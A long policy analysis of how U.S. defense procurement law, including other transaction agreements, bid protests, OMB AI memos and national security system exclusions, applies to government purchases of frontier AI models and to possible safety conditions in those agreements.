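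Judge Hertling took a narrower view in *Telesto* that June. The Army had planned a seven-step competition to replace five business systems with one. It eliminated Telesto, which then alleged that its rival, Accenture, had faked part of a software demonstration and that the Army had later made the tests easier. Hertling held that he couldn't review the conduct of the prototype phase, and added that these complaints would have failed anyway. He did review whether the project met the condition on nontraditional contractors, and found that it did.

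Under his approach, a company can challenge an agreement at the outset or after the agency decides to acquire the prototype, but not in between. He called this gap a "jurisdictional blackout". Prairie and Clark warn that agencies could exploit it by eliminating competitors during the prototype phase and delaying any formal decision to buy. By the time the court could hear the case, only one company might be left, and the department could give it the production award without a competition.

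A competitor who suspected a developer of faking a safety evaluation during a pilot might therefore have no remedy in this court at the time. Hertling left open the possibility of a suit in federal district court when an agreement involves no procurement.

The most recent ruling on jurisdiction rejects his approach. In *Blue Water Autonomy*, decided on 29 October 2026, Judge Philip Hadji agreed to hear protests from two companies after the Navy eliminated them from a competition for unmanned ships. The Navy had used its prototype authority, but said it was "no longer interested in paying industry to build prototypes" and offered a direct path to production, according to National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?*.

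Hadji reasoned that the Navy had already identified a need for the ships and that a company could win the production work only by succeeding in the prototype competition. According to Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On* (2026), a third element of his test is that the agency's main purpose must be to acquire something for its own use. The court may still lack jurisdiction over a program that only funds research or helps build a commercial market.

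The next day he ruled on the merits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid*. He found that the Navy had held one of the companies, Saildrone, to a stricter standard than a competitor, and gave the Navy 60 days to reevaluate Saildrone's proposal. Until then, the Navy may not commit more than $1.5 billion of the program's $2.1 billion to production. Blue Water lost its protest.

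These rulings show that a protest can delay substantial spending, but the case for reviewing the frontier AI agreements is less clear. OpenAI said its project was structured to lead to production, which would help a protester. But the department hadn't decided which applications it wanted, and a developer without a prototype agreement could still sell to it in other ways. A judge who followed Hadji might find a weaker connection to a procurement than in the Navy's program.

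The Federal Circuit hasn't decided the question, so other judges don't have to follow either approach. Even under Hadji's approach, the court would check only whether the department complied with section 4022 and the terms of its solicitation. If the department said in the solicitation that it would reject any model that failed a safety evaluation, a losing developer could hold it to that. The developer couldn't ask the court to add a safety evaluation that the department had left out.

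### How much the department spends this way

Prairie and Clark report that the department's annual obligations through other transaction agreements rose from $700 million in fiscal 2015 to $16 billion in fiscal 2020, then fell to about $14 billion in fiscal 2024. Purchases of COVID-19 vaccines added to the 2020 figure.

The 2024 total predates the frontier AI agreements and two policies that favor other transactions. In March 2025 a department memorandum made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default ways to buy software, and in April Executive Order 14265 set a general preference for other transactions. Congress had already told the department in 2017 to prefer them in its research and prototype programs where the Secretary thought it appropriate. Spending through other transactions has therefore probably grown since 2024, though the totals cover everything from ships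 to software and don't show how much goes to AI.

The data on individual agreements can also be misleading. HigherGov's database lists the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as about $2 million, but the department announced $200 million. The department also makes some awards through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that a single firm often manages. Records of these awards may name the managing firm but not the company that does the work.

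The public has limited ways to fill these gaps. A law printed in the U.S. Code with section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, called for annual reports to Congress on who received prototype agreements, how much the department paid and what the projects achieved. Those reports could include a classified annex. Section 4021, as published on govinfo, exempts certain information from public records requests for five years.

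## Which legal obligations remain in an other transaction agreement?

A prototype agreement for a frontier model starts with almost no standard terms. Defense officials customize the terms instead of using standard federal ones, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The agreement still binds both sides. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), its current advice to the officials who negotiate these agreements, calls them "legally valid contracts", though not procurement contracts.

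That distinction mostly determines which laws apply. Laws that cover companies in general, or anyone who deals with the government, still apply, but those that cover only procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements do not. Almost any other obligation, including a safety condition, binds the developer only if the parties write it into the agreement.

### Procurement rules that drop out

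FAR and DFARS clauses apply to a prototype agreement only if they are written into it. The Competition in Contracting Act doesn't apply either, although the prototype statute has its own, looser requirement to use competitive procedures as far as practicable. Developers don't have to certify their cost data under the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), are also exempt from the cost accounting standards. These pricing exemptions make little difference to AI safety, and a developer selling a commercial product would mostly have them anyway.

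The default rules on intellectual property matter more. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a contractor can usually keep an invention it makes with federal money, while the government gets a license to use it. Another statute governs rights in technical data under defense contracts. Neither law applies to other transactions, according to training slides from ACC (2019). Without these defaults, if a developer in a defense pilot finds a better way to detect dangerous behavior in a model, the Defense Department's right to share the method with other agencies depends on what it negotiated.

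The Contract Disputes Act also does not apply, so there is no statutory process for resolving disagreements. The FAR's standard commercial terms require a contractor to keep performing during a dispute, but that duty applies here only if the parties include it. A developer could therefore ask for the right to suspend access as soon as it finds a serious breach of its usage policy, though the department would probably refuse after its dispute with Anthropic.

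### Laws that apply anyway

Criminal law still applies, as does the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. The act could give a negotiated safety term more force. If the department paid a developer to complete a set of tests and the developer invented the results, the government might be able to sue for fraud as well as breach of the agreement.

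Congress extended the Procurement Integrity Act to prototype agreements, so it restricts leaks of bid information and some job discussions between officials and bidders. Appropriations law also applies, so an official can't promise to cover a developer's unlimited legal losses, even without the FAR paragraph that makes such promises unenforceable.

*How Chinese Telecom Ban Should Affect Prototype 'Other Transactions'*, by the government contracts lawyers Reynolds, Capito and Bell (2020), also lists federal labor law and the export rules for military technology. A developer may need a license before its foreign engineers can see technical data from a weapons project. It must also obey employment discrimination law, which covers it as an employer. Similarly, California's SB 53 covers companies as large AI developers, so they must still publish safety frameworks when they sell to the Pentagon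 through these agreements.

Agreements that involve classified information must follow the government's industrial security rules. The Department of Defense also tells its officials to make sure they can exclude restricted suppliers from work on national security systems. This power comes from 10 U.S.C. 3252, one of the two statutes the department used against Anthropic, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing a prototype agreement.

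A prototype or production agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the participants' records. Section 4022 exempts a company that has had no other agreement with government audit access in the previous year. The 2025 frontier AI agreements had ceilings of $200 million, so they probably needed the clause unless an exception applied. GAO could use the records to check whether a developer had done the tests it promised, but the clause doesn't require a developer to run any tests.

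### "Use", "obtain" or "contract"

Some laws are hard to classify because Congress didn't say whether they cover other transactions. One is Section 889, the ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, whose two parts are worded differently. Under Part A, which covers what the government acquires, agencies may not "procure or obtain" the equipment, as quoted in NDIA's *What is Section 889?*. The department obtains something through a prototype agreement, so Part A almost certainly applies.

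Under Part B, agencies instead may not "enter into a contract" with suppliers that use the equipment in their own business. Reynolds and colleagues argue that this means a procurement contract. They match "Use" in the section's heading to Part A and "Procurement" to Part B. The law is also in the procurement division of the U.S. Code, and Congress dealt with grants separately but didn't mention other transactions.

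The research statute supports the narrower reading, because it authorizes transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants" and so uses "contract" in a sense that excludes other transactions. But a prototype agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense, as the department says, and a supplier's Huawei routers pose the same risk under either kind of agreement. The text seems to favor the narrower reading, though no court appears to have settled the question.

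Other laws vary in the same way:

| Wording | Example | Does it cover a prototype agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies may not "use" a product | Kaspersky ban | Yes |
| Agencies may not "procure or obtain" a product | Section 889, Part A | Almost certainly |
| "Contract or contractual action" to obtain goods or services | Anti-Kickback Act | Probably |
| Agencies may not "enter into a contract" | Section 889, Part B | Disputed, but the department applies it |
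| Contracts for the "procurement" of goods or services | Contract Disputes Act | No |

The Department of Defense settled the Part B question in practice on the day the ban took effect. In a two-page memorandum, *Implementation Guidance for Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020), it stated that Part B applied to prototype agreements but did not explain why. It ordered officials to put one FAR clause in every new agreement and a related FAR provision in every solicitation. Officials also had to add the clause to existing agreements before extending them, renewing them or moving them to a new phase. The memorandum excluded basic research agreements.

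The Department of Defense's policy page on Section 889, *Cyber*, still lists the memorandum. The department also says in its 2023 guide that prototype agreements must comply with Section 889, the Kaspersky ban and the TikTok ban.

This is a useful precedent for AI safety even if the department misread Part B. The department put a FAR clause into a class of agreements that the FAR doesn't govern, without a rulemaking. Senior officials could issue a similar memorandum requiring a safety clause in every agreement for a frontier model. But they could also withdraw the memorandum without a rulemaking, and a developer could refuse to sign an agreement containing the clause.

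A statute would be more durable if its wording reached other transaction agreements. If the Model Testing Act forbade agencies to "enter into a contract" for an untested model, the Defense Department could argue that its prototype agreements were exempt. Congress could avoid that argument by banning agencies from obtaining untested models through "a contract or other transaction", or by banning their use, as it did with Kaspersky products.

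### Terms the department has to negotiate

Most of what a safety condition would cover depends on negotiation, including some matters that standard clauses settle in ordinary defense contracts. Cybersecurity is partly an exception. When an agreement involves controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, the Department of Defense requires its officials to follow its policy on such information and says they should ensure that the company's own systems meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. But the DFARS clause on reporting cyber incidents applies only if the parties include it. Like GSA's language-model clause, it concerns protecting information rather than harm done with a model.

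The parties must also decide what happens to the department's data. Mondaq warns that prompts, outputs and usage logs can contain government information, and that a developer may keep this information without training a model on it. A ban on training would therefore not settle how long the developer could store the prompts or whether its safety staff could read them.

The department's negotiators have more freedom to include a safety condition in an other transaction agreement than in a contract under FAR Part 12. They don't have to show that the term is customary between private companies, find it on a list of permitted clauses or obtain a deviation. Part 12's general bar on demanding unpublished technical information from software vendors doesn't apply either. The department advises its officials to assume that a sensible approach is allowed unless a law, regulation or executive order forbids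 it.

Suppose the Army wants to test an AI assistant on maintenance records. It could write a safety condition into the agreement using ordinary commercial tools:

- **Testing.** The developer gives the Army its test results for dangerous abilities before the pilot starts and again before each new version of the model.
- **Payment.** The Army makes the test report a milestone and withholds part of the price until it arrives.
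- **Incidents.** The developer reports serious safety failures within 72 hours, even if they happen at another customer.
- **Changes.** Neither side can weaken the safeguards without the other's written consent.
- **Termination.** The Army can end the agreement, and perhaps recover some of its money, if the developer hides a failed test.

The guide supports several of these methods, though not specifically for AI safety. It recommends withholding an appropriate amount when a company fails to deliver a required report, and suggests recovering the government's investment as a possible remedy after termination.

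No standard clause passes these duties on to a developer that is only a subcontractor, though the department advises officials to consider which terms subcontracts should include.

The Army does not have to ask for any of this. The guide's list of 13 subjects for negotiators to consider includes price, intellectual property, termination and accounting systems, but not safety testing. The department also discourages officials from copying old agreements or templates. This is sensible advice for unusual projects, but as a result a good safety term in one agreement may not appear in the next.

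The same freedom lets the department ask for fewer safeguards. In a FAR contract, a developer could object that an "any lawful use" term departs from commercial practice, but no rule supports that objection in a prototype agreement, so the developer can only bargain or refuse. Congress could change this by amending section 4022 to require particular terms. The Congressional Research Service has raised the possibility of making some of the guide's recommended practices mandatory, such as setting clear criteria for success before production.

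### What the frontier AI agreements contain

Some of the text of the four 2025 agreements is now public. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the agreements, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes terms that cover much more than access to a chatbot.

All four developers agreed to share information with the department, including briefings on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats, and data for measuring how well models handled defense tasks. Engineers and policy experts from the companies would join "tabletop exercises", in which participants work through a simulated crisis. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI.

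The term closest to a safety condition calls for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The developers would help the department understand the risks of forthcoming models and how to reduce them. This could give defense officials information that a commercial customer wouldn't normally get. But the published descriptions don't mention a duty to test for dangerous abilities, a minimum safety standard or a right for the department to stop a release.

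Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks creates a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is strongest if the department treats the forecasts as proof of safety. The forecasts could still provide warnings, since developers know about their unreleased models before anyone else does.

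According to the records, the classified-network terms are in an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement dated 27 February 2026, so the department seems to have expanded the existing prototype project rather than signed an ordinary contract. The amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work with combatant commands, which direct military operations. OpenAI has presented its staff's involvement as a safeguard, but under the clause, their job is to help government employees set up and use the system.

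The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released xAI and Google documents have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified deployments, so the absence doesn't show that they accepted weaker oversight.

OpenAI has published part of its agreement with the Department of War. The published clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and also refers to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it will run and update the system's safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses). It also says it won't provide models without safety training or with their "guardrails off".

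If "applicable law" means the law at the time of use, Congress or the department could permit new uses by loosening a legal limit, without amending the agreement. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can prevent this by holding the department to earlier rules. A safety condition that referred to a developer's current framework would raise a similar problem, since the developer could rewrite the framework.

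### Checking the terms from outside

These agreements are hard to verify, as one disputed phrase shows. The government gave The Intercept a document, labeled modification P00003, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. A separate paper shows that both sides signed a version of P00003 on 6 February.

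The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer first confirmed this was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that statement within hours and later said the document wasn't final, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A department spokesman said the phrase wasn't in any active contract with OpenAI. That may well be true, but neither side had released the correct version when the article appeared in September. In the 27 February amendment, all the text is redacted under the heading where the phrase had appeared.

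The draft suggests at least that the department wanted models that refused less, but it doesn't show what OpenAI delivered. To find out, outsiders would need the final wording, the definition of a refusal and some test results, and they have none of these.

The five-year exemption from public records requests covers proposals, business plans and certain technical information that companies submit when seeking an other transaction agreement, but it doesn't expressly cover the signed agreement. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for withholding the deliverables added by later amendments. Some of this secrecy is probably justified, since a full account of a model's safeguards could help an adversary get around them. It is harder to see why the government would need to hide whether a developer must report incidents.

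Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits subjects such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The public can read a proposed regulation before it takes effect, but may learn of a negotiated contract term only if a party discloses it or a court forces its release.

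Publicity can still change an agreement. Within days of announcing their February deal, OpenAI and the department responded to widespread criticism by agreeing to add protections against domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They hadn't yet signed the new language when Axios reported it. Critics could respond to the deal's terms because OpenAI had described them publicly, which neither the company nor the department had to do.

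## Which AI purchases do the White House budget office's memos leave out?

OMB can add requirements to federal purchases by memo, without a new statute or a change to the FAR. Three of its memos concern AI. In April 2025 it issued M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. In December 2025 it issued M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's order on "woke AI" in LLMs.

None of the three memos requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to publish a safety framework. A later memo could add these requirements, but if it kept the same exclusions, it would not cover some of the government's most important purchases.

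### How a memo reaches a vendor

OMB's memos are instructions to the heads of agencies. A footnote in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), limits the memo to "agencies' own use of AI" and disclaims any obligations for the public. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* also describes the memo as legally binding only on agencies, though it may affect contractors. A developer has no obligations under a memo until an agency puts the memo's content into a contract and the developer signs it.

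*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. For example, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before using an option to extend them. They should make the terms material to payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

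The Defense Department turned this into contract language on 20 October 2026, more than ten months later. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), relaying DefenseScoop, describes three templates, one of which has wording for a statement of work. That placement could help in commercial purchases, where the FAR limits extra clauses. A statement of work describes what the agency is buying, so officials may be able to add the terms there without a deviation. A vendor could object that such a term is effectively a clause and therefore subject to the same limits.

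Two sets of contract terms come closest to a safety condition. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025, M-25-22) requires contracts to let agencies regularly evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, and requires vendors to give them the access and time to do so. Under M-26-04, agencies must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card, which often lists known risks and test scores. An agency can learn something about a developer's safety practice from these documents, but the developer doesn't have to do any further testing. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

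### What each memo covers

M-25-21 is the broadest memo, covering AI that is "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of covered agencies". Its strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its effects and monitor it, and must stop using it if they can't comply. These duties don't apply to intelligence agencies or to small pilots that an agency's chief AI officer approves.

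M-25-22 covers AI systems and services that agencies acquire, but leaves out intelligence agencies and AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in its work. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them after that date.

M-26-04 covers "any LLM procured by an agency", however the agency plans to use it. The memo has the same exception for contractors' incidental use and another for models under free, open-source licenses, but no general exception for intelligence agencies. It will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

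None of the memos appears to name the Defense Department's prototype agreements, so each memo's wording matters. M-25-21 covers AI that an agency uses, so it should apply whatever kind of agreement the department signed. M-25-22 covers AI that an agency acquires, but its start date refers to "any contract awarded pursuant to a solicitation", and M-26-04 refers to models an agency has "procured". The department could argue that these two memos cover only procurement contracts. Lawyers have made a similar argument about Part B of Section 889.

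### What counts as a national security system

All three memos exclude national security systems, as defined in 44 U.S.C. 3552. The definition, which NIST's *national security system* reproduces in a glossary, covers an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses or operates for it. The system must also fit at least one of six descriptions:

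1. It involves intelligence activities.
2. It involves cryptologic activities (making or breaking codes) related to national security.
3. It involves command and control of military forces.
4. It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
5. It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
6. Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

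Congress made an exception for routine administrative and business applications, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The copy of the statute on CustomsMobile shows that this exception applies only to the fifth description of a national security system. A logistics system that isn't classified can therefore fall outside the definition even if troops depend on it, but one on a classified network remains a national security system.

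The definition depends on the system rather than the buyer or the model. The memos cover many ordinary office systems at the Defense Department, which can run the same model on both covered and excluded systems. M-25-21 excludes AI "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system, whereas M-25-22 excludes AI "acquired for use as a component" of one. If an agency bought a model for unclassified work and later also installed it on a classified network, M-25-22 would still apply to the purchase, but M-25-21 wouldn't cover the classified use.

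OMB says it excludes national security systems because, although their risks need managing, "these systems are governed through other policy". Secrecy is another plausible reason, since M-25-21 requires most agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, and a list of intelligence uses could help an adversary. But secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing test results than against testing. OMB also encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to national security systems where practicable, so it evidently doesn't think AI contract terms are unworkable there.

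### The other policy

Until June 2026, the main policy for AI in national security systems was a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. President Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in these systems that matches M-25-21 as far as appropriate. The deadline was 3 September, but it isn't publicly clear whether they met it. If they didn't, OMB's reason for the exclusion is weaker than it was in 2025, because part of the "other policy" is missing.

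Other rules cover these systems in the meantime. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for them that are at least as strict as those for other federal systems. NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing it. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn NSPM-11's principles into contract requirements.

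Some of those requirements could conflict with a safety condition. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. For example, a developer's safety framework might require it to withdraw a model immediately after discovering that the model will help users make a nerve agent. On a national security system, the developer would need the government's approval first. A safety clause for these systems would therefore need an emergency procedure that both sides had agreed in advance.

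NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This includes subcontractors, with waivers of up to a year. A developer that insisted on its own limits could therefore lose both its direct contracts and the business it had through Palantir or a cloud provider.

Experts disagree about how much protection the new national security memorandum offers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it brings testing inside the national security agencies, whereas the Biden approach relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. He wants Congress to put the safeguards into law, partly because the memorandum doesn't settle who decides what use is lawful. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz,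 a former defense official, sees more continuity than change in the text but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. EPIC, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

From the testing Nguyen describes, the government would mainly learn whether a system works for its mission. That is valuable, and may be more than a civilian agency would do, but it wouldn't necessarily show how the developer handles the risks of models it sells to other customers.

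An agency can also choose to cover national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, in force since September 2026, includes them and uses M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any part of the directive, even its list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". His objection is particularly strong for national security systems, because M-25-21 doesn't apply to them and so can't limit the waiver.

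### AI inside common commercial products

M-25-22 has a second large exclusion, which comes from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The act's definition of "AI system" leaves out common commercial products that have AI built into them, such as word processors and navigation apps.

OMB tells agencies to assess two factors:

- **Availability.** The exclusion favors products that are widely available to the public for commercial use, rather than ones that a vendor has specialized or customized for an agency.
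- **Purpose.** The product should have substantial purposes or functions besides AI. If AI is a primary purpose, the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

OMB gives the example of a word processor. One that suggests text and corrects spelling would likely be exempt, but one that an agency used primarily for its AI would likely be covered. Coverage therefore depends partly on how employees use the software, which the contracting officer has to predict.

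OMB took the exclusion from the statute and gave no separate reason for it. The exclusion makes practical sense because nearly all office software now contains some AI, and an agency can't convene a team of specialists to review every spell checker.

But neither factor concerns how capable the embedded model is. An office suite can contain the same frontier model as a chat service and give far more employees access to it. Like the COTS list, the exclusion also favors standard products over ones a developer has adapted for an agency.

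The other two memos treat embedded AI differently. M-25-21 repeats the statutory definition of an AI system, but its scope rule covers "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", so it seems to reach an AI feature inside an exempt product. An agency could then have to test the feature before a high-impact use, even though it had not obtained the contract rights to do so under M-25-22. As a partial solution, OMB suggests that the agency query the service and observe its answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back.

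M-26-04 has no exclusion for embedded products and requires agencies to request information about LLMs "integrated into other software products or services". OMB therefore had enough authority, backed by an executive order, to cover more than the 2022 definition does. A later memo on safety could do the same, or it could use a narrower exclusion, such as the one for incidental AI functions in GSA's language-model clause.

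### Four purchases

| Purchase | M-25-21 (use) | M-25-22 (buying) | M-26-04 (LLM neutrality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone chat service, civilian agency | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assistant inside an office suite, civilian agency | AI functions covered | Probably exempt if it comes with the suite | Covered |
| Model on a classified intelligence network | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it |
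| Payroll tool, Defense Department | Covered, and high-impact if it helps decide pay | Covered | Covered if it uses an LLM |

If the Agriculture Department buys a chat assistant for its staff, no exclusion applies, because AI is the product's whole purpose. Using it to draft memos wouldn't normally be high-impact. If staff began to rely on it to decide farm loans, that use would be presumed high-impact, because loan decisions are on M-25-21's list of such uses. The department would then have to test the assistant for that purpose, even though the product and the contract hadn't changed.

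If the department renews a standard office suite and the vendor has added an AI assistant to every subscription, M-25-22 probably doesn't apply, because the public can buy the same suite and it also handles documents, email and spreadsheets. If the department instead paid for the assistant as a separate add-on, the add-on would look like a product whose primary purpose is AI. Vendors can therefore influence which rules apply by how they package the same software.

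A model on a classified intelligence network meets the first and sixth descriptions of a national security system, and probably the fifth. If an intelligence agency buys the model, M-25-22 excludes it both as a national security system and because of who the buyer is. If the agency buys a chat service for unclassified office work, M-25-22 still wouldn't apply, but M-26-04 seems to, unless the agency shows that the system involves intelligence activities.

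An ordinary defense payroll system isn't a national security system, even though the armed forces couldn't function for long without pay. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about federal employees' pay, so the Defense Department would have to test a payroll tool used this way and, where appropriate, give employees a way to appeal. A chatbot that only explained payslips wouldn't need these safeguards. If the department ran either tool on a classified network, the tool would fit the sixth description of a national security system and all three memos would exclude it, even though it did the same work.

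## Do government-unique clauses drive commercial suppliers away?

Congress and the FAR Council exempt commercial sellers from many procurement rules because they expect government-unique clauses (those with no counterpart in private contracts) to raise prices and drive suppliers away. Losing a supplier matters more for frontier AI than for office chairs because only a handful of companies make frontier models. If a safety clause made one or two of them stop selling to the government, agencies would have to use weaker tools, and the clause would no longer affect those developers.

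There is decent evidence that government rules cost suppliers money, but it is much harder to show that the rules make companies stop selling to the government, or that one more clause would.

### The 18 percent estimate

The best-known figure comes from *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994), which the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand produced with TASC at the request of William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense. According to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996), the team studied 10 contractor sites, a cross section of the defense industry, and asked managers how the cost of particular activities would change if the best commercial practices replaced the department's rules and oversight. From their answers, the team identified over 120 "cost drivers" that together raised the prices the department paid by 18 percent.

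The managers were guessing what would happen under different rules, and their companies stood to gain from looser ones. The study counted the costs of the rules but not their benefits, and it urged caution in applying its results to the whole industry. GAO did not check the underlying data.

A follow-up program suggests that the department could avoid much less than 18 percent. By the end of 1995, 10 contractors working with the department to reduce oversight costs had identified savings of about $119 million, or 1.2 percent, on contracts worth $9.6 billion, not counting materials and subcontracts. GAO explained that some of the rules made good business sense and that companies would have imposed similar ones on themselves. The department objected that the program was unfinished and that drawing conclusions so early was "pure speculation." But 4 of the 10 contractors were no longer looking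 for ideas that would save much more.

Even if the estimate was right for 1994, it has little relevance to frontier AI. Ten cost drivers made up nearly half of the premium, including certified cost data, cost accounting standards and engineering drawings. Commercial sellers are already exempt from most of the pricing and accounting rules, and National Law Review reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act also exempts qualifying nontraditional contractors from several of them. The first driver on the list was a military quality specification that the department stopped using for new systems in February 1995, two months after the study came out.

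The estimate also can't show which companies stay away, because it came from companies that already worked for the department. A House panel later repeated the estimate and thought that added regulations had probably changed the cost since then, according to the Lexington Institute's *HASC Panel Report Highlights Hidden Costs In Defense Acquisition System*.

Later work has done little to replace it. RAND's *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on DOD Acquisition* (2006) noted that few studies had tried to quantify the cost of compliance, and RAND's own project studied government program offices, not suppliers. A Defense Department study, *Eliminating Requirements Imposed on Industry Where Costs Exceed Benefits* (2015), gives examples much like those from 1994, such as contractors repeatedly rechecking their cost data to keep it current.

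According to the 2015 study, inconsistent interpretation of a rule creates "costly uncertainty", and this point does apply to AI. Suppose a safety clause required new tests after any "material change" to a model. If officials at different agencies disagreed about what was material, a developer could spend more on legal advice than on the tests.

### Counting clauses

Critics of government-unique terms also point to how many there are. Congress's Section 809 Panel made the most widely used count, and trade associations have made others.

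| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier total | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 809 Panel | Clauses that may apply to commercial contracts | 57 (1995) | 165 (2018) |
| Aerospace Industries Association | Clauses on commercial items | 16 (2009) | 142 (about 2017) |
| Section 809 Panel | Clauses that flow down to commercial subcontractors | 4 (1995) | 22 (by 2019) |
| Coalition for Government Procurement | Clauses that flow down to commercial subcontractors | 4 (1995) | 27 (2025) |

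The counts all show a large increase in the number of clauses, but their totals differ. The aerospace association's figures, which Federal News Network reported as a preliminary analysis, show a rise from 16 clauses to 142, an increase of 126, but list only 114 new clauses. The association also found fewer clauses in 2009 than the panel found in 1995, so the two were presumably counting different things.

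A larger problem is that the count includes every clause that could apply, while any one contract has far fewer. It also gives the clause about texting while driving the same weight as Section 889's ban on doing business with companies that use Huawei equipment, and it includes no data on suppliers. To show that the clauses drove companies away, researchers would have to compare markets where the clauses multiplied with similar markets where they didn't, and find that sellers left the first group.

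The Section 809 Panel's count is more useful as evidence of how clauses get into commercial contracts. According to Federal Times, none of the 165 clauses implements a statute with criminal or civil penalties, six implement statutes that cite 41 U.S.C. 1906, and 22 rest on a written determination that exempting commercial purchases would be against the government's interest. The other 137 must have entered contracts some other way, so Congress deliberately overrode the exemption in only a few cases. In 2008 Congress told the Defense Department to plan how to minimize such clauses, but the panel couldn't find anything specific that the department had done.

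The FAR overhaul has since removed many clauses from commercial contracts, so the total of 165 is out of date. If the number of clauses was a major deterrent, more companies should now start selling to the government. In AI, though, it will be hard to tell whether the overhaul caused any increase, because the market is growing so quickly that new sellers would probably have arrived anyway.

### What reluctant companies say

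For *Military Acquisitions* (2017), GAO interviewed 12 innovative companies that didn't typically do business with the Defense Department. GAO sorted the challenges they described into six groups. One was government-specific contract terms, and the others were the complexity of the department's process, long contracting timelines, unstable budgets, inexperienced contracting staff and concerns about intellectual property.

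One company compared what it took to prepare two proposals for similar products. The defense proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while the commercial one took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. The defense proposal therefore needed at least 50 times as much labor, and the gap would be large even if the company exaggerated. But these figures describe the work of bidding, and removing a few clauses from the final contract might barely reduce that work.

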